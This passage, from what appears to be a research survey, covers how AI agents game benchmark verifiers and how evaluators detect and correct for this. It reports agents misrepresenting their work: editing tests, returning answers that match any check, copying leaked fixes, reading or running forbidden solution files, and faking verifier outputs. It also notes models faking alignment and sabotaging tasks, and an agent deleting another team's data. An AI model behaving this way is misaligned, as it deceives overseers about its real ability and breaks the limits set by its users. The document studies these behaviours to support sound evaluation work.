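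One violation came from a version of Core War, a game in which small programs fight inside a simulated computer. GPT-5.6 Sol read the simulator's source code and saw that the programs' contents determined the random numbers for the match. It added a meaningless value to its program, tried a range of values and kept the one that produced the random numbers most favorable to it. In an unearned pass that was not a violation, an agent fetched a web page and received only the introduction, then claimed that the article confirmed its answer. The judges found no evidence that it was targeting a weakness in the grading.

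Separating violations from other unearned passes helps with repairs, since a violation usually means the evaluator has an opening to close, while the other unearned passes mean the verifier checks too little. The distinction matters less for judging a score, since both kinds of pass inflate it. On SWE-bench Pro, the judges found violations on only two of the 104 tasks GPT-5.1 Codex passed, a violation rate of 2%, but they labelled its passes on another 29 as unearned. Together, these make the share of unearned passes, which the paper calls the integrity gap, 30%.

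The 30% may be too high, because some categories under the milder label are loosely defined. One covers agents that edit files far outside the task's scope, even though, by the category's own definition, such edits don't establish that the pass was unearned.

To check the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 cases (87%), but people who give most runs the same label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. One of the two researchers was consistently harsher than the other.

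On all three labels, the two agreed on 31 runs, and the judges gave the same label as they did every time. But that comparison leaves out the eight runs that people found hardest. Even for the easier runs, 31 correct labels out of 31 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%.

### Violation rates on SWE-bench Pro

The audit's largest swings were on SWE-bench Pro, where agents could often find the developers' fix in the project's history:

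| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be slightly understated, because a task counts if any passing attempt contains a violation, and Opus had three attempts at each task while Fable 5 had one.

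The fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because each model's rate covers only the tasks it passed. If a model passes a task only by copying the fix, and its successor stops copying and fails, the task drops out of the successor's rate instead of counting as an honest pass. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the 49 tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed a violation on 12 of those 13.

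Comparing only the 36 tasks that both models passed corrects for this. On these tasks, Fable 5 has 24 violations (67%) and Fable 5.1 has four (11%). The drop shrinks from 62 points to 56, so the change in tasks explains only about 7 points of it (calculated before rounding). The effect is smaller still for the OpenAI models, because Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than Sol but had 71 fewer violations.

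These figures don't show that the newer models are more honest. Luo and colleagues used existing runs, which differed in whether agents could reach the project's history or the internet, so the newer models may have had less opportunity to cheat.

The highest rates also do not describe agents in general. Counting each task once for every model that passed it, SWE-bench Pro accounted for 138 of the audit's 196 violations but only 458 of the 3,391 passes. On MCP Atlas, which tests the use of online tools, the judges found nine violations among 1,937 passes.

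### Tracing a hack from exposure to credit

A judge that looks for suspicious behaviour can mistake an opportunity to cheat for actual cheating, or a failed attempt for a successful one. HackDetect, which Shao and colleagues presented in July 2026, tries to prevent this by requiring evidence that the evaluation exposed something that could affect the score, that the agent used it, and that the verifier gave credit for the result.

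HackDetect first works out from the benchmark's documents what the task was meant to test and what the agent wasn't supposed to see. It then deliberately selects too many steps that might matter. A language model, GPT-5.5 in most of the audit, examines these one at a time. It can read the saved files but can't run anything. For each link, it must cite the event, lines of a file or score record that support its answer, and a program rejects any citation to something that doesn't exist.

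AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, has examples of complete and incomplete chains. In one task, the agent had to produce a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 16 numbers in order. The best known network is public, and the task description gave its size, 60 comparisons. The agent printed that network and received full marks, which completes the chain. In another task, the agent had to write a fast program to match records from two tables, and the expected results were in a folder it could read. It never opened the folder and wrote a genuine program, so there was an exposure but no hack.

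A score can also be wrong when the agent has exploited nothing, as with the empty WildClawBench submission that received full marks. HackDetect still counts this as a measurement failure.

Shao and colleagues tested HackDetect on 53 hand-labelled runs from Frontier Science, OpenAI's collection of research problems. In 38 of these runs, the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. HackDetect flagged 31 runs, and 29 of them were real cases of copying, which gives a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.76.

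The full audit covered 2,385 runs. On Frontier Science, HackDetect found a misleading score in 331 of 494 passing runs, or 67.0%. The rate was similar for GPT-5.5 (65.0%) and Kimi-k2.6 (69.7%), which suggests that the exposed papers matter more than anything specific to one model. In five other groups of runs, the rate was 0%.

Four of those five groups came from the research team's internal test suites, and part of the team works at Tencent. Private tasks have no published solutions to copy, so a low rate is plausible. But outsiders can't check the rate, and a detector that missed nine of 38 hacks on Frontier Science could also have missed some here. Shao and colleagues consider shortcuts based on patterns in the test data among the hardest to detect.

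### How much a shortcut adds to the score

Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut with what they call the Mislead gap:

*G* = *S*_exploit − *S*_intended

*S*_exploit is the score with the shortcut and *S*_intended is the score on the same task without it. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs averaged 0.403, so *G* = 0.850 − 0.403 = 0.447. They found a usable comparison in four other cases:

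| Case | Shortcut | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench, book summary | The verifier accepted an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the evaluation program | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Working out hidden targets from feedback on repeated submissions | 0.835 |
| MLS-Bench, finding causes | The data listed causes before effects | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Copying from the source paper | 0.447 |

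The five comparisons vary in quality. For WildClawBench, the researchers rescored the same submission with a validity check, which isolates the fault exactly. They had built the MLS-Bench shortcut themselves, and the EdgeBench figures come from that benchmark's designers.

The Frontier Science figure of 0.447 is the difference between the average scores of two groups of runs, which Shao and colleagues describe as a comparison with source-free runs on the same tasks. If the agents in the lower-scoring group looked for the paper and failed to find it, they may also have been less persistent or less skilled, and part of the 0.447 would reflect that. Rerunning the same tasks with the papers blocked would give a cleaner estimate.

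The error in a benchmark's average differs from *G* because it also depends on how many runs used the shortcut. On Frontier Science, 331 of 960 runs, or about 34%, were misleading passes. If each gained 0.447, the average over all runs would be too high by about 0.15.

### How far to trust an automated judge

HackDetect's precision of 0.94 won't hold on a benchmark where hacking is rare. It wrongly flagged two of the 15 runs in which the agent hadn't copied, or 13%. These errors barely lowered its precision because the agent had copied in most of the sampled runs. Among 1,000 passing runs with ten hacks, the same detector would catch about eight hacks and wrongly flag about 130 other runs, so only about one flag in 17 would be right.

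An evaluator can reduce false alarms by having the judge rate suspicion on a scale and using runs with known labels to choose the cut-off. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses ratings from 0 to 10 and sets the cut-off so that the judge flags 5% of honest runs. In the example above, which has ten hacks, this cut-off would still produce about 50 false alarms. When hacking is rare, someone has to check every flag by hand before it changes a score.

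Missed hacks are harder to notice. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested six models as detectors on TRACE, a set of 517 coding conversations, 268 of which contain reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare up to ten.

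These figures are macro F1 scores, which average a detector's performance on hacked and honest runs, although the paper sometimes describes them as the share of hacks detected. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on an even mix of the two, so the 45% is a poor result. On single conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no honest runs as hacks but missed most of the hacks.

The detectors did best on mechanical hacks such as edited tests. They did much worse when they had to understand what the user wanted, such as when an agent misused a tool or padded its code to look thorough. They often excused a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted the work or because the agent had been open about what it did. They also tended to treat fake implementations as merely poor engineering, and a more explicit prompt didn't fix this. An evaluator could still put examples of these mistakes into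 the judge's instructions. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Agreement between judges can hide errors like these. The three best detectors on TRACE agreed with one another on 91% of verdicts despite their low scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found the same problem on a small scale. Its two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 cases. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, and the human label contradicted them in five of the 23. Because the 25 cases were deliberately difficult, these figures don't measure the judges' overall accuracy.

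*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, found that its judges agreed more on how to rank runs by suspicion than on which label each run deserved. Suspicion ratings are therefore a sensible way to choose which runs people should read first, even if the labels are too unstable to publish.

### Comparing many runs at once

Comparison helped every detector on TRACE, and some evidence is visible only across multiple runs. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) presents Meerkat, which groups similar trajectories and then has an agent search the groups for a problem described in ordinary language.

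The audit covered 364 trajectories from the submission that then led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with a score of 81.8%. The software around the model gave it files of notes, which on two tasks contained the exact answer. One note recorded that an earlier run had failed because it gave the wrong answer, and included the right one. The agent copied that answer and confirmed it by checking the same notes. The submission's developers had cheated, and the model had followed the instructions it received.

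On Cybench, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). Stein and colleagues say this is nearly four times the rate found in earlier audits, including CAISI's, though the audits may not have covered the same runs. Meerkat also found a hack on BountyBench, another security benchmark. The agent couldn't get the vulnerable program to run, so it wrote a separate script that created the file the verifier checked for.

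Comparing runs had a modest advantage over reading them one at a time on labelled reward-hacking data, where the simpler judges already did fairly well. Comparison may also work less well when hacking is common. The TRACE detectors did worse as the share of hacked runs in a group rose, perhaps because honest work no longer provided a clear contrast. This could be a problem on a benchmark like Frontier Science, where most of the passes in a group might be copied.

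Someone who knows how the grouping works can also evade it. Stein and colleagues added text to trajectories, optimised so that related ones landed in different groups, and Meerkat's average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01. They tested this on a harder problem, harmful requests split across many conversations, so the effect on detecting reward hacking is unknown.

People can also compare runs using visualization tools. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* describes a program that displays agents' actions as points a reviewer can search and open. Its developers used it to find that Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the designers have removed, had a previously unknown leak through the project's history.

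### Why published rates differ so much

Published figures for reward hacking run from under 1% to nearly 100%. Much of the difference comes from what each one counts:

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (Luo and colleagues, Fable 5.1 on MCP Atlas) | Tasks passed with a violation | Tasks that all the compared models passed |
| 1% (CAISI, o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified) | Passes with changes that clearly wouldn't work | All tasks, one run each |
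| 3.4% (Stein and colleagues, Cybench) | Passes obtained by cheating | Passing runs |
| 16% (the June hacker–fixer paper) | Tasks that an attacking model could hack | All tasks |
| 22% (Shao and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified) | Runs with a misleading score | Runs already selected as suspicious |
| 66.7% (Shao and colleagues, AutoLab) | Tasks with an exposure | All tasks |
| 67.0% (Shao and colleagues, Frontier Science) | Runs with a misleading score | Passing runs |
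| 69% (Zheng and colleagues) | Runs that contain reward hacking | Runs selected for close study |
| 73% (Luo and colleagues, Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro) | Tasks passed with a violation | Tasks that both compared models passed |
| Nearly 100% (the BenchJack audit) | Tasks that a purpose-built exploit passed | All tasks in each of nine benchmarks |

The two figures of about 67% measure different things, although the paper's abstract reports them together as evidence of exposures and reward hacking. The Frontier Science figure is the share of runs that gained credit from a shortcut, 331 in all. The AutoLab figure is the share of tasks that had an exposure, 24 of 36, and in several of those the agent did the work honestly.

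Changing the denominator can cut a hacking rate by half or more. The 331 runs are 67% of the passes on Frontier Science but 34% of all runs. Cursor's figure of 63% for copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro is also a share of the passes. Zheng and colleagues found hacking in 314 of 456 runs, but they had chosen those runs from more than 31,000, and their selection included exploits that someone had told the agent to attempt. The rate in the larger collection is unknown, but it would be about 1% if no other run contained a hack.

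Auditors also disagree about what counts as a hack. According to Zheng and colleagues, benchmarks differ on whether to include failed attempts, minor rule violations, or honest solutions that follow an abandoned exploit.

Hacking rates can differ widely even when they are counted the same way. Luo and colleagues cite METR, which found that OpenAI's o3 hacked 30.4% of its runs on the RE-Bench benchmark and 0.7% on HCAST. They suggest that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the scoring function there. A rate measured on one benchmark, with one level of access, is therefore not a general measure of how often a model cheats.

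### Recalculating the score

The simplest correction counts every unearned pass as a failure. Applied to the tasks in Luo and colleagues' SWE-bench Pro sample, it gives:

| Model | Tasks | Passed | Unearned | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 94.3% | 62.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 74.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
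| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 31 | 100% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 73 | 100% | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 4 | 92.3% | 88.5% |

The correction changes the models' ranking. Fable 5 falls from well above Fable 5.1 to well below it, and two OpenAI models that were level end up 40 points apart. Two models originally passed all 104 tasks, which suggests that the sample favours tasks they were already known to pass, so the original scores aren't ordinary benchmark results. The correction also penalises Opus 4.7 too heavily, because a task with one dishonest pass in three attempts may also have had an honest one.

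For someone who wants to know what a model can do, all the corrected scores are probably too low. A model that copied a fix might have solved the task without it. With the pass rate split as before into earned passes *p*_G and hacked passes *p*_H, the score without the shortcut would be

*p*_G + *r* · *p*_H,

where *r* is the share of hacked tasks that the model would have passed anyway. Counting hacks as failures sets *r* to 0, and leaving the score alone sets it to 1.

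For Fable 5, these extremes are 18.6% and 74.3%. CAISI suggests that evaluators who find only a few violations can discard those runs. Discarding Fable 5's 39 unearned passes would leave 13 passes on 31 tasks, or 42%. This estimate is accurate only if Fable 5 would have done as well on the discarded tasks as on the rest, which is unlikely if agents cheat mainly on hard tasks.

Cursor's sealed reruns imply an *r* of about 0.74 for Opus 4.8, and the same value would give Fable 5 a corrected score of 60%. Fable 5's *r* may be somewhat lower, judging by Fable 5.1's results. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 compared tasks on which Fable 5 had a violation, and at least 20 of those passes contained no violation. If the two models were equally capable, that would give an *r* between 0.56 and 0.67.

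With estimates this far apart, the evaluator should close the loophole and run the tasks again. If a rerun isn't possible, the evaluator can substitute results from a similar system. For the Terminal-Bench submission, Stein and colleagues replaced the result of each trajectory that mentioned the notes files with the result from the next-best submission that used the same model. The score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and the submission dropped from first place to 14th. This may overcorrect, because the notes clearly contained the answer for only two tasks.

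The judge's own errors also affect the result. If it catches a share *s* of hacks and wrongly flags a share *e* of honest passes, the share it flags is *f* = *s*π + *e*(1 − π), where π is the true share of hacks. Solving for π gives

π = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

On Frontier Science, *f* is 0.67, *s* is 0.76 and *e* is 0.13, so π is about 85%, well above the 67% that Shao and colleagues reported. But *s* comes from only 38 hand-labelled hacks and could plausibly be from 0.61 to 0.87. If *s* were 0.87, π would be 73%, and if it were 0.61, the formula would give more than 100%, which is impossible. The reported rate is probably too low, but 53 labelled runs are too few to tell by how much.

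Auditing only the runs that passed can lower a score but never raise it. The verifier may also have rejected honest work, so the evaluator should read a sample of failed runs and correct any wrong verdicts there too. Otherwise, a model that has more false rejections than other models will still look worse than it is.

Outsiders can repeat the calculation only if they have the trajectories. SWE-bench publishes the trajectories of its leaderboard entries, and people used them to work out how far the leak through project history had affected the published results. When the tasks must stay secret, CAISI suggests releasing a representative part of the transcripts, or at least describing how the runs were set up and how the evaluator checked them for cheating.

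## Testing whether agents use an opening and whether instructions stop them

Auditors of ordinary runs have to infer from a transcript whether the agent cheated. An evaluator can avoid much of this guesswork by planting an opening, which means leaving a known shortcut in the task and recording whether the agent takes it. For the refund task, the evaluator could leave a database login in a file and log every use of it. An honest refund never needs the login, so any write to the status field made with it is a hack.

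An auditor's exploit shows that a hack is possible. Evaluators can plant an opening to measure how often an agent chooses to hack, and the rate depends heavily on the kind of opening.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding tasks so that no correct program can pass. If a function should return 4 when given 2, one version of the benchmark changes the test to require 5, while the other has one test that requires 4 and another that requires 5. The prompt tells the agent to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so an agent that passes has broken the instructions.

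GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of programming-contest problems with one altered value. Some agents edited the tests. Others counted how often a test had called their function and changed the answer on the second call. When one test required an error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote an error code that compared as equal to any string.

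This design records violations unusually reliably, but the reason for a violation is less clear. An agent may believe that the test reflects a requirement the description left out. Claude Opus 4.1 once defended its change as preserving compatibility with older software, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. The design also can't show whether an agent would cheat on a task it could solve honestly.

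*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on 154 contest problems, most of them solvable. The agents could read and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them, but the evaluator held back some tests. Automated checks flagged suspicious work for human review. On the 145 problems with sound tests, reviewers confirmed one hack by OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, three by Claude Code running Sonnet 4 and one by Gemini CLI. On the other nine, whose tests rejected some valid answers or were wrong, the three agents hacked four, three and two problems, respectively.

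The low rates on sound problems depend on what counts as a hack. Claude Code also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on about a fifth of those problems. A heuristic solution might solve small inputs properly but return a fixed answer for large ones. Three of these programs passed both the visible and the held-out tests, so neither set caught them.

### Files that record who opens them

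In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted openings in text games such as Wordle. The agent gets a small simulated file system alongside each game. Depending on the game, the file system may contain the answer, source code with an exploitable bug, or the opponent's instructions. A program flags each use of these openings, so nobody has to judge the transcript.

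Across 12 models and 21 games, agents hacked in 17.2% of their three-game series. Average rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but each model's rate could differ greatly between openings. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened a hidden answer but exploited a bug in 28% of the series that contained one. An agent that had hacked once in a series of Wordle games almost always hacked again. By then it knew where the answer was, which may fully explain the repetition, though the researchers call hacking "addictive".

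*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. It added an "admin" folder with the task's reference solution and tests to the agent's container, and logged all access to those files. When the prompt contained no warning, agents opened the files in 23% to 48% of runs, depending on the model.

A log of file access doesn't show why the agent looked or whether it used what it found, and it doesn't record hacks that don't touch the folder. The paper describes a note in the folder as indicating that agents should stay out, but the note only explains what the files are for, so an agent that hadn't been warned broke no explicit rule by opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had found the reference solution in the tests and offered to redo the task without it. Despite this disclosure, a pass from that run is poor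 evidence of skill.

### Shortcuts that arise in ordinary work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on multi-step jobs, such as searching logs and speeding up programs, in workspaces with the kind of material that real evaluations leave exposed by accident. In one job, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them.

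Fixed rules applied to the command logs flagged runs as hacks. Manual checks found three false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no missed hacks among 50 unflagged runs. Hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. Every model hacked more on versions that took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts, and the rates for the two Claude models rose to 1.8% and 1.2%.

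The small percentages call for caution. Thaman describes ten six-step instances of each kind of job, so a single hacked step out of 60 would be 1.7%, yet some reported rates for individual kinds of job are as low as 0.4%. The large gaps between models are more credible than the exact figures.

*BAITBENCH* plants its shortcuts in the data. In one task, the agent predicts a value for each row of a table, where each row belongs to an entity such as a user. The same users appear in the training data and the public test data, so the agent can average a user's earlier values instead of learning a general pattern. This works on the public test but fails on a hidden test with new users. The judges found hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven agents across the benchmark's three tasks.

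Some of that 57.1% is debatable, because in half the runs the prompt asked the agent to improve the public score and did not warn against this kind of shortcut. A data scientist told only to maximise that score might well use the user's identity. But most of the agents usually showed in their transcripts that they had recognised the problem.

Several of these studies found more hacking on harder tasks, but ImpossibleBench found less. This makes sense, because agents can't pass its tests honestly however easy the original task was, and a more complicated program is probably harder to hack.

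### One model, very different rates

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran four of their models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, on two of the other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Opening | Rate across the four models | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Tests that no correct program can pass | 78% to 100% | Whether the agent cheats when it can solve the task |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, no warning | Exposed solutions and tests | 23% to 45% | Hacks that leave the planted files alone |
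| EvilGenie | Visible tests that the agent can edit | At most 2% | Shortcuts outside contest programming |

The ranking of the models changed too. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the terminal tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's hacking rate on one of these benchmarks will hold for another kind of opening.

METR found in 2025 that o3 hacked in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench and 0.7% on HCAST. RE-Bench's visible scoring function is one possible cause of the gap. Another is the difference in tasks, since RE-Bench consists of research-engineering tasks and HCAST covers a broader range of work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR also found that models showed awareness that their behaviour went against what users wanted.

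METR's later results don't form a steady trend. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's finding that GPT-5 reward hacked in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) across the two sets. But Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling such rates. It recommends reporting what the agent could inspect, the number of independent runs, how the evaluator decided what counted as a hack, and whether the behaviour persisted after someone closed the loophole.

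### Telling the agent not to cheat

An instruction costs almost nothing, so it is the obvious thing to try before rebuilding an evaluation. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni tested four warnings of increasing precision. The vaguest mentioned a possible "hacking vulnerability" and told the agent to avoid it. The next mentioned an information leak, the third banned opening files with solutions or tests, and the last banned reading the admin folder. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files:

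| Model | No warning | Possible vulnerability | Information leak | No solution or test files | No reading the admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

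For four of the five models, even the vaguest warning cut the hacking rate by roughly half, and a hint about the kind of opening cut it much further. But an evaluator who knew about the admin folder would delete it instead of warning the model about it. Roth and colleagues therefore treat the vaguest warning as the most realistic, and a substantial amount of hacking remained under that warning.

Gemini's hacked runs rose from 41 to 52 after the vague warning, though with one run per task the increase could be chance. It is clearer that its hacking rate did not fall until the prompt banned specific files. In one run, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution would be an unintended exploit and decided that it was valid problem-solving. GLM-5.2 got around the most precise ban by running the scripts in the folder. It reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running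 them.

### Dreadnode's prompt study

In July 2026, the security company Dreadnode published the prompt experiment with the most models. Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models the same 23 hacking puzzles from Cybench under three prompts, for 1,518 runs. They left internet access open, so agents could look for published solutions.

The baseline prompt had no rule against cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to search for the solution or read the secret string from the test's own files. The severe prompt listed the prohibited actions, said that the evaluation was monitored and threatened automatic failure. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every transcript, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements.

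| Prompt | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes with cheating | Passes without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 78 | 132 |
| Standard | 18.6% | 30 | 174 |
| Severe | 8.5% | 11 | 174 |

The standard row covers 21 models, because Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without attempting the puzzles under that prompt.

At baseline, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, far above the 3.4% Stein and colleagues found on Cybench, but the two figures measure different things. A pass counts as cheated here if the agent looked for a published solution at any point, even if it found nothing and solved the puzzle itself. The baseline also had no rule against cheating, while other evaluations often have one.

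Between the baseline and severe prompts, cheated passes fell by 67 and honest passes rose by 42. If the prompt had no other effect, the models could have earned about 63% of those 67 passes honestly. That share is close to the estimates from sealed reruns on SWE-bench Pro, and is another reason not to treat every hacked pass as a task the model couldn't do.

The full version of *Every Model Cheats* attributes small increases in attempted cheating under anti-cheating prompts to ordinary variation between runs. This corrects the study's best-known claim about prompts, made in a shorter July blog post with the same title, that they had backfired on four models (Kouremetis, 2026). Each model attempted each puzzle once per prompt, so differences of up to four puzzles out of 23 can easily arise by chance. Gemini 3 Flash had a larger increase, from 7 puzzles with attempted cheating to 16 under the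 standard prompt, but this isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Under the severe prompt, it attempted no cheating.

There is better evidence that the prompts changed how agents cheated. Between the baseline and severe prompts, runs with improper web searches fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which agents probed the test's own files and systems rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not probed at baseline did so under the severe prompt. An evaluator who adds a warning should therefore check for other ways of cheating as well as the one agents used before.

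### Giving the agent an honest way out

ImpossibleBench suggests that an agent also needs something legitimate to do when it can't pass. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change reduced o3's cheating from more than 85% to 33%. Just removing the demand to pass every test made little difference.

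Prompts had less effect on the SWE-bench tasks, where a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's rate fell further, to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. For the broken refund form, an evaluator could let the agent report that it couldn't repair the fault, and score that report differently from a false claim of success.

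Warnings were least effective on BAITBENCH. A rule against using leaked data and similar shortcuts lowered the average hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, but most models changed little. Asking agents to write an assessment of each experiment's validity made no measurable difference. Agents can probably follow a ban on opening a file more easily than a rule that requires them to recognise a flaw in their own statistical method.

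BAITBENCH similarly summarises METR's 2025 results as showing that prompts can reduce hacking, but only in narrow settings. A one-week project published by BlueDot tried to reproduce METR's finding for o3 on a single RE-Bench task. The model hacked in all ten runs, and clearer rules didn't help. Adding a sentence threatening disqualification reduced this to three runs in ten. The sample is small, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

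Adding a warning also changes what the score means. A score obtained under a threat of disqualification measures how the agent behaves under that threat, and users may not repeat the threat when they give the agent ordinary work.

### The newest rates

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a reward-hacking benchmark that compares 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest reported rate, at 62.8%.

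Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, so knowing which company made a model doesn't reliably predict its behaviour. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The low rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are consistent with the drop in violations that Luo and colleagues found on SWE-bench Pro.

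Twenty-five scenarios with five runs each would make 125 runs per model, so a rate of 0.8% would be one hack. That result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is clear. Gray Swan also defines reward hacking broadly. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is harmful but different from deceiving a verifier.

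Agents may also recognise that an opening was planted, which raises a more basic doubt about these tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and explicitly tentative study of a test with a planted shortcut. When one added sentence in the prompt told the agent that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

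Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across the full set of planted tests, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task whose grader had an unplanned flaw, the model exploited it. If a model avoids whatever looks like bait, planted tests will understate how often it exploits real flaws. An evaluator can check for this by comparing results on the planted tests with an audit of passing runs on tasks with unintended flaws.

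### How training produces the habit

Companies train many agents by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic verifiers. A hack that passes the verifier during training gets the same reward as honest work, so training makes similar behaviour more likely. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) lists this effect among the findings of recent research.

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, hacked 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, hacked 13.9% of the time. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison suggests that reinforcement learning increases hacking but doesn't isolate its effect. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder, reached a compatible conclusion from its cybersecurity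 tests, which is that cheating depends substantially on how developers trained a model, including their alignment training, and not only on its capability.

Reward hacking learned on one set of tasks can spread to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of small-scale training, reports hacking on two other sets of coding problems. The rates were lower on the harder set, probably because the hacks were harder to carry out there.

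MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that when a model learned to hack coding tasks during reinforcement learning, it also faked agreement with its training goals and engaged in sabotage in some tests. These problems grew as the hacking began, but not in a comparison run that penalised hacking. The researchers had given the model information about possible hacks, so the study provides little evidence of how often a model would discover them unaided. According to InternetUA, Anthropic research from August 2026 also found that cheating learned in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

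One explanation is that training teaches a model to try to satisfy its grader. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in July 2026, in work that Kouremetis and colleagues cite to explain their own results. They took versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more.

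If that explanation is right, training on a wider variety of tasks may not end the habit, because working out what the grader rewards could raise an agent's score on all of them, especially where the verifiers are weak.

### Whether a well-behaved agent excuses a weak verifier

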